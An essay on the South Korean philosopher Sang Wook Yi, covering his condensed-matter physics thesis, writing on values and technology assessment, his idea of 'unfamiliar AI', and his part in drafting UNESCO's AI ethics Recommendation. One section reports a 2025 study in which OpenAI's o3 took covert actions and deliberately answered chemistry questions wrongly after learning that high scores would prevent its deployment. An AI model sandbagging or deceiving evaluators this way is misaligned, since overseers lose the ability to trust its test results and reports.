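# Sang Wook Yi: from philosophy of science to AI ethics at Hanyang University

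## Who is Sang Wook Yi, and what was he trained in?

Sang Wook Yi (이상욱, also romanised Yi Sang-wook) is a South Korean philosopher of science. He is a professor of philosophy at Hanyang University in Seoul, with a joint appointment in artificial intelligence, and was president of the Korean Society for Philosophy of Science from 2021 to 2023. Outside Korea, he is probably best known for helping to draft an international text on the ethics of AI for UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture.

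That text is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (the Recommendation), which UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2021. Yi was one of the 24 experts in the Ad Hoc Expert Group, which wrote the draft in 2020. He had joined COMEST, the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology, in 2018. COMEST is a standing body that advises UNESCO. The other part of his policy work is technology assessment, the study of a new technology's likely social effects. South Korean law requires this assessment, and the country has carried it out since 2003.

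Yi came to this work from physics. In an essay on quantum physics published in March 2026 in Horizon, the magazine of the Korea Institute for Advanced Study, he recalls studying physics as an undergraduate at the end of the 1980s and being drawn to the measurement problem. Quantum theory represents the spin of an electron, for example, as a combination of "up" and "down", weighted by the numbers a and b. The theory's basic equation describes how such combinations change over time, but never reduces them to a single term. If the same equation governs the instrument that measures the spin, the instrument also ends up in a combination, of a pointer at "up" and a pointer at "down". Yet physicists always find the pointer in one place, at "up" with probability |a|² and at "down" with probability |b|². Textbooks account for this by adding a rule for measurements, but the theory doesn't specify which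 physical processes count as measurements, so it is unclear when the rule applies.

Those were also years of political upheaval in Korea. Yi later wrote about how Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the 1962 book that popularized the term "paradigm", was received in Korea. The opening line, reproduced on the *Special Issues* page of the journal *East Asian Science, Technology and Society*, describes the 1980s as "the dark age of an authoritarian regime".

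### The 2001 thesis

Yi took his doctorate at the London School of Economics. His thesis, *How to model macroscopic worlds Towards the philosophy of condensed matter physics* (2001), concerns the branch of physics that studies solids, liquids and other matter in which huge numbers of particles interact strongly. A gram of iron holds about 10²² atoms. Nobody can solve the equations of motion for that many particles, and a complete list of their positions would not, by itself, explain why iron stops being a permanent magnet above 770 °C. In *More is the Same*, a paper on such changes of state for physicists and philosophers, Kadanoff (2009) asks more generally how ordinary matter can take such diverse forms.

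Physicists answer questions with models, which are usually simplified stand-ins that people can study in place of some part of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the billiard-ball model of a gas and the Bohr model of the atom as standard examples. Many models contain deliberate falsehoods, such as frictionless planes and point masses, so philosophers ask how anyone can learn about real things from them.

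Yi proposes that condensed matter physics consists essentially of three activities, which he calls model-building, model-exploring and model-based understanding. In model-building, general theories such as statistical mechanics (the theory that relates the behaviour of bulk matter to the probable arrangements of its particles) serve as a methodology for constructing models. In model-exploring, physicists investigate what a model implies on its own and what it could imply under additional constraints. They often use approximations at this stage, and Yi examines several distinct roles these play in gaining knowledge. The last activity is model-based understanding, in which he argues that a well-understood model, with the help of suitable "interpretative models", can give physicists their best representation of the phenomena, which he calls a substantial theory.

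The division implies that understanding a model is separate from understanding the world. A physicist may know exactly what follows from a set of equations but not whether any real material behaves that way.

### An illustration: a simple magnet

A textbook model of a magnet illustrates the three activities. The example does not come from the thesis, though Yi does discuss the two methods it uses, mean field and renormalization.

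In the Ising model, physicists represent each atom as an arrow on a regular grid that can point only up (s = +1) or down (s = −1). Each pair of neighbouring arrows contributes an energy of −J when they are parallel and +J when they are opposed. Under the rules of statistical mechanics, an arrangement with total energy E has a probability proportional to exp(−E/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The probability rule comes from the general theory, but the physicist chose to make the arrows two-valued and to let only neighbours interact. This helps make sense of the idea that a general theory guides the construction of a model without doing all of it.

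Now explore the model. In three dimensions nobody has an exact formula for the magnetisation, because every arrow depends on its neighbours, which depend on theirs. The mean-field method cuts the knot. Take one arrow with z neighbours, and replace each neighbour by the average value m of all the arrows in the material. The single arrow then has energy −zJm when it points up and +zJm when it points down, and the probability rule gives its average value as tanh(zJm/kT). But this arrow is no different from any other, so its average must also be m:

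m = tanh(zJm/kT)

With T_c defined as zJ/k, the equation becomes m = tanh(m·T_c/T). One can solve it by guessing a value for m, putting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. At half of T_c, a first guess of 0.5 leads to 0.76, then 0.91, then 0.95, and settles near 0.96, so almost all the arrows line up. At twice T_c, the same guess leads to 0.24, 0.12, and 0.06, and shrinks to zero. The approximate model therefore changes sharply at T_c. Below T_c the material is a magnet even with no outside field, and above it the arrows cancel out.

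One line of algebra gives all of these results, but some of them are wrong. For a chain of atoms with two neighbours each, the mean-field method gives a transition at kT = 2J, but the exact solution has no transition above zero temperature. On a square grid, the method gives 4J, while the exact answer is about 2.27J. On a cubic grid, it gives 6J, while computer calculations give about 4.5J. Just below T_c, the method also makes m proportional to the square root of the distance from T_c, an exponent of 1/2, but the true exponent for the model in three dimensions is about 0.33.

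The mean-field equation can be an inexact description of the original magnet model or an exact description of a different one, an infinitely large imaginary material in which every arrow interacts equally and very weakly with every other. This fits a distinction by the philosopher John Norton, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An approximation describes the target inexactly, whereas an idealisation introduces a second system, real or fictitious, to stand in for the target. Someone interested in how physicists learn from models would therefore want to look closely at approximations, since a step that looks like mere calculation can replace the system being studied with another.

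If "up" means that a site holds a molecule and "down" means that it is empty, the Ising model of a magnet becomes a model of a gas that condenses into a liquid. In the 1950s, specialists in magnetism preferred more realistic models. Physicists came to accept the Ising model as physically relevant in the 1960s, largely because it agreed with new measurements on argon and oxygen. That success with fluids then helped its standing as a model of magnets. The equations had not changed, but physicists now had an interpretation that connected them to laboratory measurements, which is roughly the role Yi's scheme gives to interpretative models.

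### Why "complementation" and not "reduction"

Yi's most contestable claim, about how general theories relate to one another, is that "complementation and cooperation" describe the relation between thermodynamics and statistical mechanics better than reduction does. Thermodynamics deals with heat, work, temperature and pressure without mentioning atoms, while statistical mechanics starts from the particles. A common view is that thermodynamics reduces to statistical mechanics, meaning that its laws can be derived from the newer theory, which leaves thermodynamics as a convenient summary. Yi finds several layers of interaction between the two.

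Another example that is not Yi's own illustrates what cooperation could mean. In 1873 Johannes van der Waals derived an equation for fluids by assuming that molecules have a definite size and attract each other. At low temperatures, the equation's pressure curve has an absurd stretch where pressure rises as the fluid expands. Two years later, James Clerk Maxwell replaced that stretch with a flat line, which represents boiling at constant pressure, and used a purely thermodynamic argument to set the line's height. The molecular model gave a sensible account of boiling only after this thermodynamic correction.

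A defender of reduction could fairly reply that the absurd stretch came from van der Waals's approximations and that an exact calculation from statistical mechanics would never have produced it, so thermodynamics corrected only the approximations and not the deeper theory. The reply is correct as far as it goes, but exact calculations are rare in this field. Yi asks how physicists in fact come to understand many-body phenomena, and what they could derive with unlimited powers of calculation is only part of the answer.

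Phase transitions, the abrupt changes between states of matter, sharpen the dispute. In statistical mechanics, an abrupt change can appear only if something is infinite, usually the number of particles, but real magnets are finite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Batterman takes these infinite limits as a sign of emergence, the appearance of something new at the larger scale, while Jeremy Butterfield holds that they are compatible with reduction. *Is More Different?* (Mainwood 2006) examines the "New Emergentists", a movement influential among physicists that bases its case on discoveries in condensed matter physics. On the other side, *Why Isn't There Only Physics?*, a doctoral thesis from King's College London, uses case studies from condensed matter physics and quantum field theory to argue that reductions do succeed, and that they explain from the bottom up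 why higher-level descriptions are novel and autonomous.

Both camps can appeal to the renormalization group, the technique Yi studies at the end of his thesis. For the magnet, physicists roughly divide the grid into small blocks, replace each block with a single arrow that follows the majority, work out the energy rule for the new arrows, and repeat. At most temperatures, repeating these steps leads towards complete order or complete disorder. At T_c the description stays the same from one scale to the next, and physicists can calculate exponents such as the 0.33 above by studying how the description departs from that fixed point. The procedure also explains why magnets and fluids share the same exponents. The details in which they differ matter less and less as the blocks grow. An emergentist can stress that the atomic details turn out not to matter, and a reductionist can answer that physicists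 established this by starting from the atoms.

Yi argues that mean-field and renormalization methods in condensed matter physics complement each other. The magnet suggests why he would still value the cruder mean-field method. The mean-field equation shows in a few lines that two phases exist and which quantity distinguishes them. Renormalization gives the correct behaviour near T_c and shows that the mean-field exponents can be trusted only in spaces of more than four dimensions. Yi also compares these methods with their counterparts in quantum field theory, the theory of elementary particles, which has no agreed equivalent to a magnet's natural smallest length, the distance between neighbouring atoms.

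"Complementation" is a more modest claim than emergence. It means only that physicists need both the large-scale and small-scale theories to build and understand their models, even if everything at the large scale can be derived from the small. This is hard to deny. Whether it conflicts with reduction depends on what "reduction" means, and a reductionist who cares only about derivability in principle could accept most of it.

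### The 2002 paper and Nancy Cartwright

A year after the thesis, Yi published *The nature of model-based understanding in condensed matter physics*, an eleven-page article in the journal *Mind & Society*. Its title refers to understanding, the last of his three activities and the most philosophically important, since building and exploring a model are of limited interest unless they lead to an understanding of something outside it. The article cites *The Dappled World* (1999) by Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science then at the London School of Economics. Cartwright argues that the laws of physics hold only under rather special conditions, many of which people have to arrange, so science is a patchwork of local laws and not a pyramid with fundamental physics at its base.

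In his thesis, Yi, like Cartwright, resists the idea that everything else can be deduced from a basic theory, and looks for scientific knowledge in models. But Cartwright stresses the limits within which each law applies, whereas Yi is interested in how several general theories work on the same problem. The citation is evidence that he engaged with her book, but not that she supervised him, and the library record of the thesis names no supervisor. Another small sign of his attachment to the book is the user name "dappled" in his published e-mail address, which appears under his 2006 columns and on the Harvard-Yenching Institute's *YI Sang-wook* page.

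By 2006 he was a professor of philosophy at Hanyang and was writing about similar questions for a general audience. One column, *과학지식은 ‘발견’인가 ‘발명’인가* ("Is scientific knowledge 'discovery' or 'invention'?"), starts with how people ordinarily use the two words. Yi writes that you can discover a café that has just opened across the road, but you cannot invent it on the spot unless you are daydreaming. Jeans, black-bean noodles and studio flats are inventions, though similar clothes, dishes and dwellings existed before them. Clothing, cooked food and houses were also inventions if you go back far enough, so the common-sense distinction becomes less clear. Yi had spent years studying models, which physicists make up in order to find things out, so he was probably never going to find the choice between the two words simple.

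In another column from that year, *‘과학기술’인가, ‘과학’과 ‘기술’인가?*, Yi examines the Korean compound *gwahak-gisul*, "science-technology", in the same way, asking whether it names one thing or two. People name Einstein or Galileo when asked for a famous scientist, and Edison when asked for a famous engineer. Yi points out that Galileo, Darwin and Newton had to solve the technical problems of their own research, and that good scientists needed a practical talent for devising observations and experiments. He was now writing about technology as well, but he was still a philosopher of science by profession, and the Harvard-Yenching Institute recorded that as his field when he was a visiting scholar there from August 2008 to June 2009.

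## How did he come to work on AI ethics at Hanyang?

Yi came to AI ethics through his earlier interests in the place of value judgements in science and the public's part in decisions about technology. He was writing about both by 2006. The year he joined Hanyang is uncertain. The earliest firm evidence of his post there is the byline of a column from February 2006, five years after his thesis.

According to the biographical notes under his columns, Yi studied physics at Seoul National University, stayed for graduate work, and completed the coursework for a doctorate in the history and philosophy of science before taking his doctorate in London. The notes also list him as a philosophy 교수 ("professor") at the London School of Economics, but Koreans use the word loosely for university teachers, so he may not have held a chair. He was probably back in Korea by the spring of 2004, when a lecturer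 named 이상욱 taught the philosophy of social science in a Korean programme in the history and philosophy of science.

### Values and the public in the 2006 columns

In the February column, Yi attacks the idea that science deals only in facts and leaves values to the humanities. He suspects the idea survives because it lets both sides feel superior. The column is part of the series "Science seen through philosophy", which also includes the columns on discovery and on "science-technology".

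Yi starts by distinguishing statements that are true or false, such as "This morning's low was minus three", from statements that express a value, such as "winter ought to be cold". A scientist who calls one theory better than another is also making a value judgement, since "better" presupposes a standard such as accuracy or simplicity. Yi expects most scientists to object that a better theory has little in common with a better person. He grants that experts agree more easily about accuracy than about good and evil. But he compares judging theories and judging people to two pushes, one that sends an innocent woman under a train and one that saves a child from a car. Newton's second law applies to both pushes, despite their differences.

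His historical example is Copernicus. Yi writes that most astronomers of the time saw the merits of a sun-centred system but rejected it because nobody could detect the yearly shift in the stars' positions that it implied, and because no theory of motion yet supported it. Kepler and Galileo pursued it because they valued its beauty and promise. Yi concludes that such judgements are ultimately subjective, which is a stronger claim than the case supports. Newton later supplied the missing physics, astronomers measured the shift in the 1830s, and the disagreement ended. The case is better evidence that scientists have to choose which theory to work on before the decisive evidence comes in.

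By August, Yi had turned to technology. He suggests that the idea that technology is applied science came from engineers, who from the nineteenth century on distinguished themselves from trial-and-error craftsmen by calling their work scientific. He mentions AI in passing, as a branch of engineering that can add to the scientific understanding of intelligence.

Yi thinks it is too simple to say that scientists study nature and engineers make artefacts, because physicists also study things like lasers, which probably never occurred on Earth until people built them. He then tries a finer distinction, that the things scientists make could in principle occur without us, while a television depends on human purposes. A ball of gold 1,000 km across may exist somewhere beyond the Milky Way, since no known law forbids it, but nobody will ever find a Samsung television out there. Yi doubts this distinction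 too, because we rely on current theory to judge what could occur naturally, and that theory is partly a human construction.

By October Yi had decided that the difference was basically cultural, and he was asking what Korean organisations meant by the "science culture" they were promoting with camps, festivals and television programmes. He approved of the events but not of the assumption behind them, known as the deficit model, that people who know more science will think better of it. Yi writes that research in many countries has refuted this assumption, finding no clear correlation between how much people know and how they rate scientific research. Learning more can even make a vaguely favourable person more critical. Disputes over genetically modified food in Europe and a nuclear waste site in Korea suggested to him that trust depends on how frankly scientists discuss the dangers of their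 work. He added that Korean research is often publicly funded, so researchers need to win public agreement for it.

### Technology assessment

The same issue affects technology assessment. From the 1970s, governments in several rich countries set up offices for this work. South Korea's technology assessment law took effect in July 2001, and the Korea Institute of Science and Technology Evaluation and Planning (KISTEP) ran the first assessment in 2003, on the convergence of nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology. According to a press report from April 2004, critics complained that the study stressed the market prospects of new technologies over their social effects, and some suspected that officials had delayed publication by four months because of its negative findings. Civic groups called for an assessment institute fully independent of the science ministry.

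Yi described Korean technology assessment in *Greatest benefit of AI is the human-machine collaboration* (2020), an interview with the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch institute that does comparable work. For years, he says, Korean officials expected people to believe them because they were the experts, which is the deficit model he had criticised in 2006. After the democratic uprisings of the 1980s and 1990s, the country developed a strong tradition of public engagement, and since 2015 the assessments have increasingly involved the public. He cites the 2008 candlelit protests against American beef imports, which drew up to a million people, as an example of what happens when a government ignores people. The government eventually allowed the imports, but with restrictions.

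KISTEP dates from 1999 and the law from 2001, although Yi says in the interview that the government established KISTEP and introduced the law together in 2003.

His own role at KISTEP is also unclear. Rathenau Instituut describes him as a former "chairperson and committee member" without naming the committee or giving dates. A president heads KISTEP, so he probably chaired a committee that it convened, perhaps for one of the assessments.

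Yi objected to the assessments' habit of sorting a technology's effects into "positive" and "negative". He argues that this fails for new technologies, and gives the example that people read fewer paper books. This is a harm if reading on paper is worth protecting for its own sake, or if nothing else does the same job. It looks more like a neutral change if people read as much as before on screens. An assessor who calls it negative has already decided these questions, probably by the standards of people who grew up with paper books. A technology can also change those standards, so the next generation may not see the change as a loss.

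Yi's objection applies best to changes in how people live, where they disagree about what is worth keeping. It is weaker for effects such as injuries and poisoned rivers, which are bad by almost anyone's standards, and an official with a budget to spend still needs to know which effects to prevent first. The objection also helps explain why Yi cares about public participation, because experts can't decide for everyone else which effects count as harms if the facts alone don't determine it.

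### From science ethics to unfamiliar AI

Yi was meanwhile teaching and writing for future scientists as well as philosophers. In 2008 he contributed to a 649-page Hanyang textbook that introduces science and engineering students to the philosophy of their subjects. In 2011 he co-edited a book on the ethics of science, and that October Changbi published *과학철학* ("Philosophy of Science"), a 518-page book that Hanyang's repository lists under his name. Yi added ethics to his earlier interests. The *About Us* page of UNIST CISAR, a research centre in Ulsan with which he collaborates, lists research ethics among his fields, along with the philosophy of physics and biology.

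Yi's best-known idea about AI appears in a 2018 chapter, where he calls today's systems "unfamiliar AI" (낯선 인공지능) because they produce results that look intelligent without the intentions or awareness that people read into them.

One of his examples is the English clergyman William Paley's 1802 argument that anyone who found a watch on a heath would infer a watchmaker from the way its parts worked together, and that living things likewise imply a designer. Darwin later explained how natural selection could produce such intricate arrangements without anyone planning them. Inferring a clever mind from a clever product therefore works for watches but not for eyes and wings. People learned to make this inference when only humans wrote letters or painted portraits, and they still apply it to software.

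Another example is "The Next Rembrandt", a portrait made public in 2016. A team used software to analyse Rembrandt's surviving paintings, generated a new face in his style and printed it in layers that imitate brushwork. A viewer who didn't know this would naturally wonder what the painter had seen in the sitter, but there was no sitter, and the software wasn't looking at anyone. The team did have plenty of intentions, and the portrait seems to be their work in the way that a photograph is the photographer's. But they aimed to make a convincing Rembrandt, which is different from having the interest in a particular person that a viewer finds in the face.

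In his third example, Yi imagines a personnel system that chats kindly with the staff and then dismisses them. If a human manager did this, it would be cruel or hypocritical, and the employees would look back over the earlier conversations for signs of what was coming. The machine's conversations may contain no such signs, because the friendly talk and the decision to dismiss can come from separate calculations, neither of which involves any feeling about the employee. The harm is still real, because people confide in something that seems to like them.

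Shin Sang-kyu, a philosopher at Ewha Womans University, also uses the expression. In slides from 2024, Shin writes of the threat of "unfamiliar intelligence" and remarks that people have no experience of beings who are their intellectual equals. Shin also mentions the Neanderthals, who once lived alongside modern humans. Yi was still using "unfamiliar intelligence" in the titles of his talks in 2024 and 2025.

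### Can AI deceive people?

In writing about unfamiliar AI around 2018, Yi also stated that AI cannot deceive people. Deception is ordinarily understood to require saying something false and intending the other person to believe it. A system without intentions can mislead people, as a broken clock does, without deceiving them.

The claim now looks wrong as a description of how AI systems behave. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for "covert actions", in which a model withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. OpenAI's o3 model took such actions in about 13% of test runs, and special training cut this to 0.4%. In one test, o3 came across a document stating that models that scored too well on a set of chemistry questions would not be deployed. It then worked out in its written reasoning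 how many questions to get wrong, and got them wrong. Unlike a broken clock, the model gave false answers because of what the testers would conclude from them.

None of this shows that o3 felt an intention to deceive, or felt anything. If deception requires a conscious intention, Yi's statement may still be true, and a behavioural test couldn't refute it. But many people would say a system deceives if it systematically produces false beliefs because they serve some goal, and by that definition the statement is now false. The second definition matters more to someone relying on a model's answers, since a false report does the same damage whether or not the model consciously intended it. Yi already makes much the same point about kindness with his personnel system. He could consistently have said that AI can deceive people in an unfamiliar way.

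### Practical risks and the choice of what to optimise

In December 2019 Yi spoke at a conference in Seoul on AI and posthumanism, the rethinking of what is special about human beings. His *Posthumanism in the Age of AI* (2019) is subtitled "Expanding Humanistic Attitude", which suggests he wanted to widen humanism rather than abandon it. An article he published in January 2020 ends with a similar thought.

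In that article, *Artificial Intelligence and Existential Risk*, Yi examines the worry that a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity's existence, and argues that developers should pay more attention to "practical risks", meaning harms that AI already causes or probably will cause soon. His main example is discrimination, which he traces to two faults in the data a system learns from. The data may be skewed, so that some groups are missing or under-represented, or it may represent society accurately and carry over its prejudices. Collecting more data can fix the first fault but not the second. If a company rarely promoted women, a system trained on a complete record of its promotions will learn to keep passing them over.

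Yi argues that people need to respond to these risks immediately, whether or not AI is improving exponentially. In his view, they should uphold existing values such as justice and also redefine human values more inclusively. The urgency is hard to dispute, but it doesn't clearly follow that practical risks deserve more attention than existential ones. Existential risks may also need work now, especially if they would take decades to address. Ranking the two also requires a view on how likely superintelligence is and how soon it might arrive, which Yi sets aside when he argues for urgency.

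Later that year he gave Rathenau Instituut a Korean example of a practical risk. Engineers on a government research project had collected data on teenagers' eating, sleeping, exercise and whereabouts, and used AI to look for ways to reduce delinquency. One option was to minimise the hours that teenagers spend awake after midnight. Yi objects that the engineers based the optimisation on the common-sense notion that teenagers who stay up late get into trouble, without the social research needed to test it. Nobody put the result into practice. He also objects more broadly that someone must choose which variable to optimise before the AI can start, and that for a social problem this choice is partly political. The February 2006 column makes a similar point about theories, that a scientist has to decide what counts as better before picking the best one.

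In the same interview he says that discussions of AI should not focus too much on biased systems, and admits that people could misconstrue this. His position is compatible with an article that had made bias its main example eleven months earlier, despite the apparent tension. Yi thinks that people are biased without intending to be and that AI can help them see it. A system trained on an accurate record of past decisions may well reveal a pattern that the decision-makers never noticed.

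### His offices, and the word "ethics"

By the end of 2020, Yi was directing Hanyang's centre for the ethics, law and policy of science and technology. That October he gave a workshop talk titled *Philosophy of Science at Work, a Personal Experience* (2020), so he evidently still saw his applied work as philosophy of science. In 2021 he became president of the Korean Society for Philosophy of Science. The date of his joint appointment in AI is unclear. The Rathenau Instituut's profile of him mentions the centre but not the appointment, which weakly suggests that the appointment came after 2020.

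The centre's name puts ethics next to law and policy, and Yi has argued that "ethics", as people use the word in international discussions of AI, is broader than its usual Korean translation, 윤리 (*yulli*), which in everyday use tends to suggest personal morality and proper conduct. Someone who understands AI ethics in that narrower sense will expect a list of rules for engineers, and may think it is enough for the engineers to be decent people. The engineers on the delinquency project may well have been decent people who wanted to keep teenagers out of trouble. "Ethics" in the broader sense also covers whether a government should gather data on where teenagers spend their time, and who gets to decide that the project should aim to have fewer of them awake after midnight.

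## What did he do in the drafting of UNESCO's Recommendation?

The Recommendation's drafters used "ethics" in this broader sense. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a copy of the text they finished in September 2020, treats ethics as a basis for judging and guiding AI technologies, and for accepting or rejecting them. The drafters declined to equate ethics with law. Yi later explained in a Korean commentary how they worked and where they disagreed.

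He had two roles at UNESCO at the time. He had been on COMEST since 2018, and the Rathenau Instituut profile from December 2020 lists him as a member, with no mention of an office. He seems to have remained on the commission until at least 2023. The Recommendation's drafters used COMEST's 2019 preliminary study of AI ethics when they described AI's effects on education, science, culture and communication. Yi may well have worked on that study, but the drafts credit it to the commission as a whole. His second role began in March 2020, when UNESCO's Director-General set up the Ad Hoc Expert Group.

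### From March 2020 to November 2021

UNESCO's member states had asked in November 2019 for the Recommendation to be ready by their next General Conference, two years later. According to Yi's commentary, the group's 24 experts came from UNESCO's six regions, four from each, which gave Africa as many seats as Western Europe and North America combined.

The experts met online because of the pandemic and wrote UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), dated 15 May, in about six weeks. UNESCO then asked for comments from outside the group in June and July, partly through regional meetings. According to *AI and Ethics* by IRCAI, a research centre in Ljubljana under UNESCO's auspices, the centre hosted one of these meetings and helped combine the feedback from the others.

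The experts revised the text until early September 2020. They cut its six values to four, partly because they now described trustworthiness as the result of putting the principles into practice rather than as a value. Governments then negotiated over the September draft, so the later changes are their work, not that of Yi's group. The General Conference adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021, according to UNESCO's own edition.

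Yi also describes a practice called "parking". When the participants could not agree on a passage, they set it aside, moved on to parts they could settle, and returned to it later. This kept an argument about one word from holding up a text of more than a hundred paragraphs. It probably also left the hardest questions for last, when time was short and vague wording was tempting.

Most of what is known about who argued for what comes from Yi, and another member of the group might remember the arguments differently. The published drafts show what changed and roughly when, but not who took which position.

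### Human beings, and the moral status of AI

One dispute was about how human-centred the text should be, and whether an AI system might ever have moral status. A being has moral status if people owe it some consideration for its own sake, as most people think they owe a dog but not a car. A firmly human-centred text makes it harder for a company to blame its software when something goes wrong. But UNESCO wanted the text to last, and nobody in 2020 knew what AI systems would be like decades later.

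Yi reports this dispute without saying which side he took. His idea of unfamiliar AI doesn't show it either, because he was describing the systems of the time, not every system people might build.

The experts' wording became a little more open between May and September. In UNESCO's May version, they wrote that AI could in the long term challenge humans' special sense of "experience and consciousness", but added that "this is not yet the case". By September they had replaced "consciousness" with "agency" and deleted the second statement. They were firmer about the law, writing in the September draft that states should not give AI systems legal personality and that ultimate responsibility must always lie with people or organisations.

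That still leaves the moral question open, because something can have legal personality without moral status, or the reverse. A company can own property and sue people, though hardly anyone thinks it can suffer, and courts generally do not treat a dog as a legal person even though it can suffer.

The governments later made a small change that bears on the question. The experts had warned against AI that threatens the harmonious coexistence of "humans, non-humans, and the natural environment", and "non-humans" includes robots. The adopted text (UNESCO, 2022) replaces "non-humans" with "other living beings". The governments may only have wanted clearer wording, but the new phrase includes animals and excludes machines, including AI.

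The text could also treat nature in a more or less human-centred way. Protection of the environment came last among the six values in May, but "environment and ecosystem flourishing" came second of four in September. Even then, the experts wrote that humans and other living beings need the environment to enjoy the benefits of AI, which seems to get the priorities backwards.

### What happened to "harmony"

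According to Yi, Germany opposed including harmony among the values and African states supported it. The preambles of both drafts mention the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles, a Chinese initiative, but the experts explained the value in terms that sound more African. They wrote in UNESCO's May version that every human is part of something larger that is "diminished when others are diminished". The South African archbishop Desmond Tutu used very similar words to explain *ubuntu*, the idea that a person is a person through other people. On this view, an AI system that degrades one group harms everyone else too.

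One objection is that "harmony" can mean the absence of dissent, and governments have appealed to it when silencing critics. The September draft did little to ease this worry, since it called for "non-conflictual" relations "tending towards consensus". Strikes and lawsuits are conflicts, and some people have no other way to get justice. Supporters could answer that solidarity is different from obedience to a government, but the draft did not make the difference clear.

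The experts kept the word in September, under the heading "Living in harmony and peace". The governments then removed it, and the value became "Living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies" in UNESCO's adopted text. The governments also deleted "non-conflictual", replaced "consensus with others" with "care for others", and added freedom and autonomous decision-making to the things that AI should not undermine. These changes all address the worry about dissent.

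The opponents of harmony had the word removed, but its supporters kept much of the idea. In the Recommendation, people still belong to a greater whole, which now "thrives when all its constituent parts are enabled to thrive". Yi's commentary describes the September draft, so a reader who relies on the commentary could easily think that harmony is still one of the Recommendation's values.

### "Should" or "must"

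The participants also argued over whether to write "should" or "must". A UNESCO recommendation is not a treaty, so "must" creates no new legal duty. The choice still affects how strongly a campaigner or a court can cite the text against a government. The drafters settled on "should" for most purposes and used "must" mainly where states already had duties under international law, as with human rights.

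The governments went through the wording again after September. A comparison of UNESCO's September draft with UNESCO's adopted text shows what they did to some of the commitments:

| Subject | September 2020 draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing responsibility for AI to a person or organisation | "must always be possible" | States "should ensure" that it is possible |
| Solidarity of technologically advanced countries with the least advanced | An "obligation" | A "responsibility" |
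| Knowing that a decision rests on an algorithm | People "have the right to be aware" | People "should be fully informed" |
| Avoiding bias | "All efforts" | "All reasonable efforts" |
| National sovereignty in the use of data | "Should be respected" | "Must be respected" |

The governments loosened four of these commitments and tightened one that protects governments. But they also strengthened the text by adding that nobody should use AI for social scoring (rating citizens on their general behaviour) or mass surveillance, neither of which the experts had mentioned in their principles.

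States are free to ignore the Recommendation, so its value depends on whether they use it. In a 2024 issue brief for the Korean National Commission for UNESCO, Yi judged that it had meaningfully influenced the governance of AI, though he has a stake in that judgment because he helped write the Recommendation.

### Data sovereignty

Data sovereignty is the claim that a state has authority over data gathered from its people and territory. In UNESCO's September draft, the experts applied it to data "generated within or passing through" a state's territory. They added that states must comply with international law when regulating such data, and should base their rules on respect for privacy and other human rights.

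The idea appeals to countries whose citizens supply data to foreign companies. If an American company collects data on millions of Kenyans and uses it to build a profitable product, Kenya may get little in return. Yi told the Rathenau Instituut that South Korea sympathised with African countries on this point. Koreans were arguing over whether Facebook and Google could justify collecting user data without giving back some of the benefits. The United States, home to both companies, had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and had no vote on the Recommendation.

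South Korea's interests were divided, however. Yi placed it somewhere between developed and less developed countries in AI. Its start-ups were expanding into South-East Asia, Europe and South America, and international rules aimed at Google would also apply to them. He said Korea resented how the American companies did business but also wanted to be "out there".

In these remarks Yi was describing his country's position. Speaking for himself, he warned that dictatorships could misuse data sovereignty. A government might, for example, order a messaging company to store its records inside the country and then demand the records of opposition supporters, while presenting all of this as a defence against foreign companies. Authority over data "passing through" a territory reaches further, because it could cover a message between two foreigners that crosses the country by cable.

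The experts' references to human rights rule this out on paper, but a non-binding text is unlikely to stop a government that already ignores the right to privacy. But Yi's warning does not show that states should give up the power to regulate data about their citizens. If a democracy lacks that power, foreign companies will largely decide what happens to the data.

The governments removed the term "data sovereignty" from the paragraph that had defined it, but kept most of its meaning. Under UNESCO's adopted text, states "can regulate" the same kinds of data. Removing the term does little to prevent the misuse that Yi feared. The new sentence against mass surveillance addresses that misuse more directly, since it concerns what a government does with the data it has obtained.

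### Why less transparency can be better

Yi also argued that partial transparency can be better than full transparency. There is a good case for this, even though it sounds odd from someone who had criticised Korean officials for expecting people to trust the experts.

In UNESCO's September draft, the experts distinguished transparency, which can show people how each stage of a system works, from explainability, which means making its results intelligible. A company could release every number in a large neural network without making its results intelligible. A similar distinction applies if a tax office uses software to choose which returns to audit. Publishing the whole system could teach tax cheats how to avoid an audit, and the data might expose other people's finances. Most taxpayers would also learn very little from the code. Someone facing an audit mainly needs to know why the software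 picked them and how to object.

The experts agreed that the right level of transparency depends on the context, and that transparency sometimes conflicts with safety and security. They wanted each state to consider the field in which people use a system, the risks, who is asking for the information, and whether the algorithm can be explained. Where they foresaw serious harm to human rights, they thought developers might have to share code or data.

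Someone still has to decide what to leave out, and a company that prefers secrecy can usually find a security reason for it. The governments partly addressed this problem. They added privacy to the interests that may limit transparency, but UNESCO's adopted text also provides that people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and take their case to a staff member who can correct it. With those protections, partial transparency could be more useful to the person affected than a complete copy of the code.

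### Adaptive governance

The participants also disagreed about whether to rely on hard regulation, meaning binding laws with penalties, or soft regulation, such as guidelines and voluntary certificates. Yi told the Rathenau Instituut that Bangladesh, Singapore, the Philippines and Japan, like South Korea, had struggled with this choice at the Asia-Pacific consultation. They wanted their own AI industries and did not want strict rules to hold them back. He added that everyone would benefit from international regulation against the unethical collection and use of data.

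Yi himself preferred to try self-regulation first. The usual argument for this is that companies know their systems better than legislators do, and that a detailed law may be out of date by the time it takes effect. But self-regulation only works if developers notice when something is wrong. Yi complained that the engineers on the delinquency project had not noticed, which makes it harder to see why he would trust developers to go first.

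The drafters settled on adaptive governance, in which each country adjusts its rules to its own conditions and to changes in the technology. UNESCO's September draft combines soft and hard measures. For the soft measures, the experts encouraged states to certify AI systems and recognise one another's certificates, without creating too much paperwork for small companies. For the hard measures, they called for liability rules and strong enforcement when AI harms people. They also recommended "regulatory sandboxes", in which a government can try out a rule in a safe environment before making it law.

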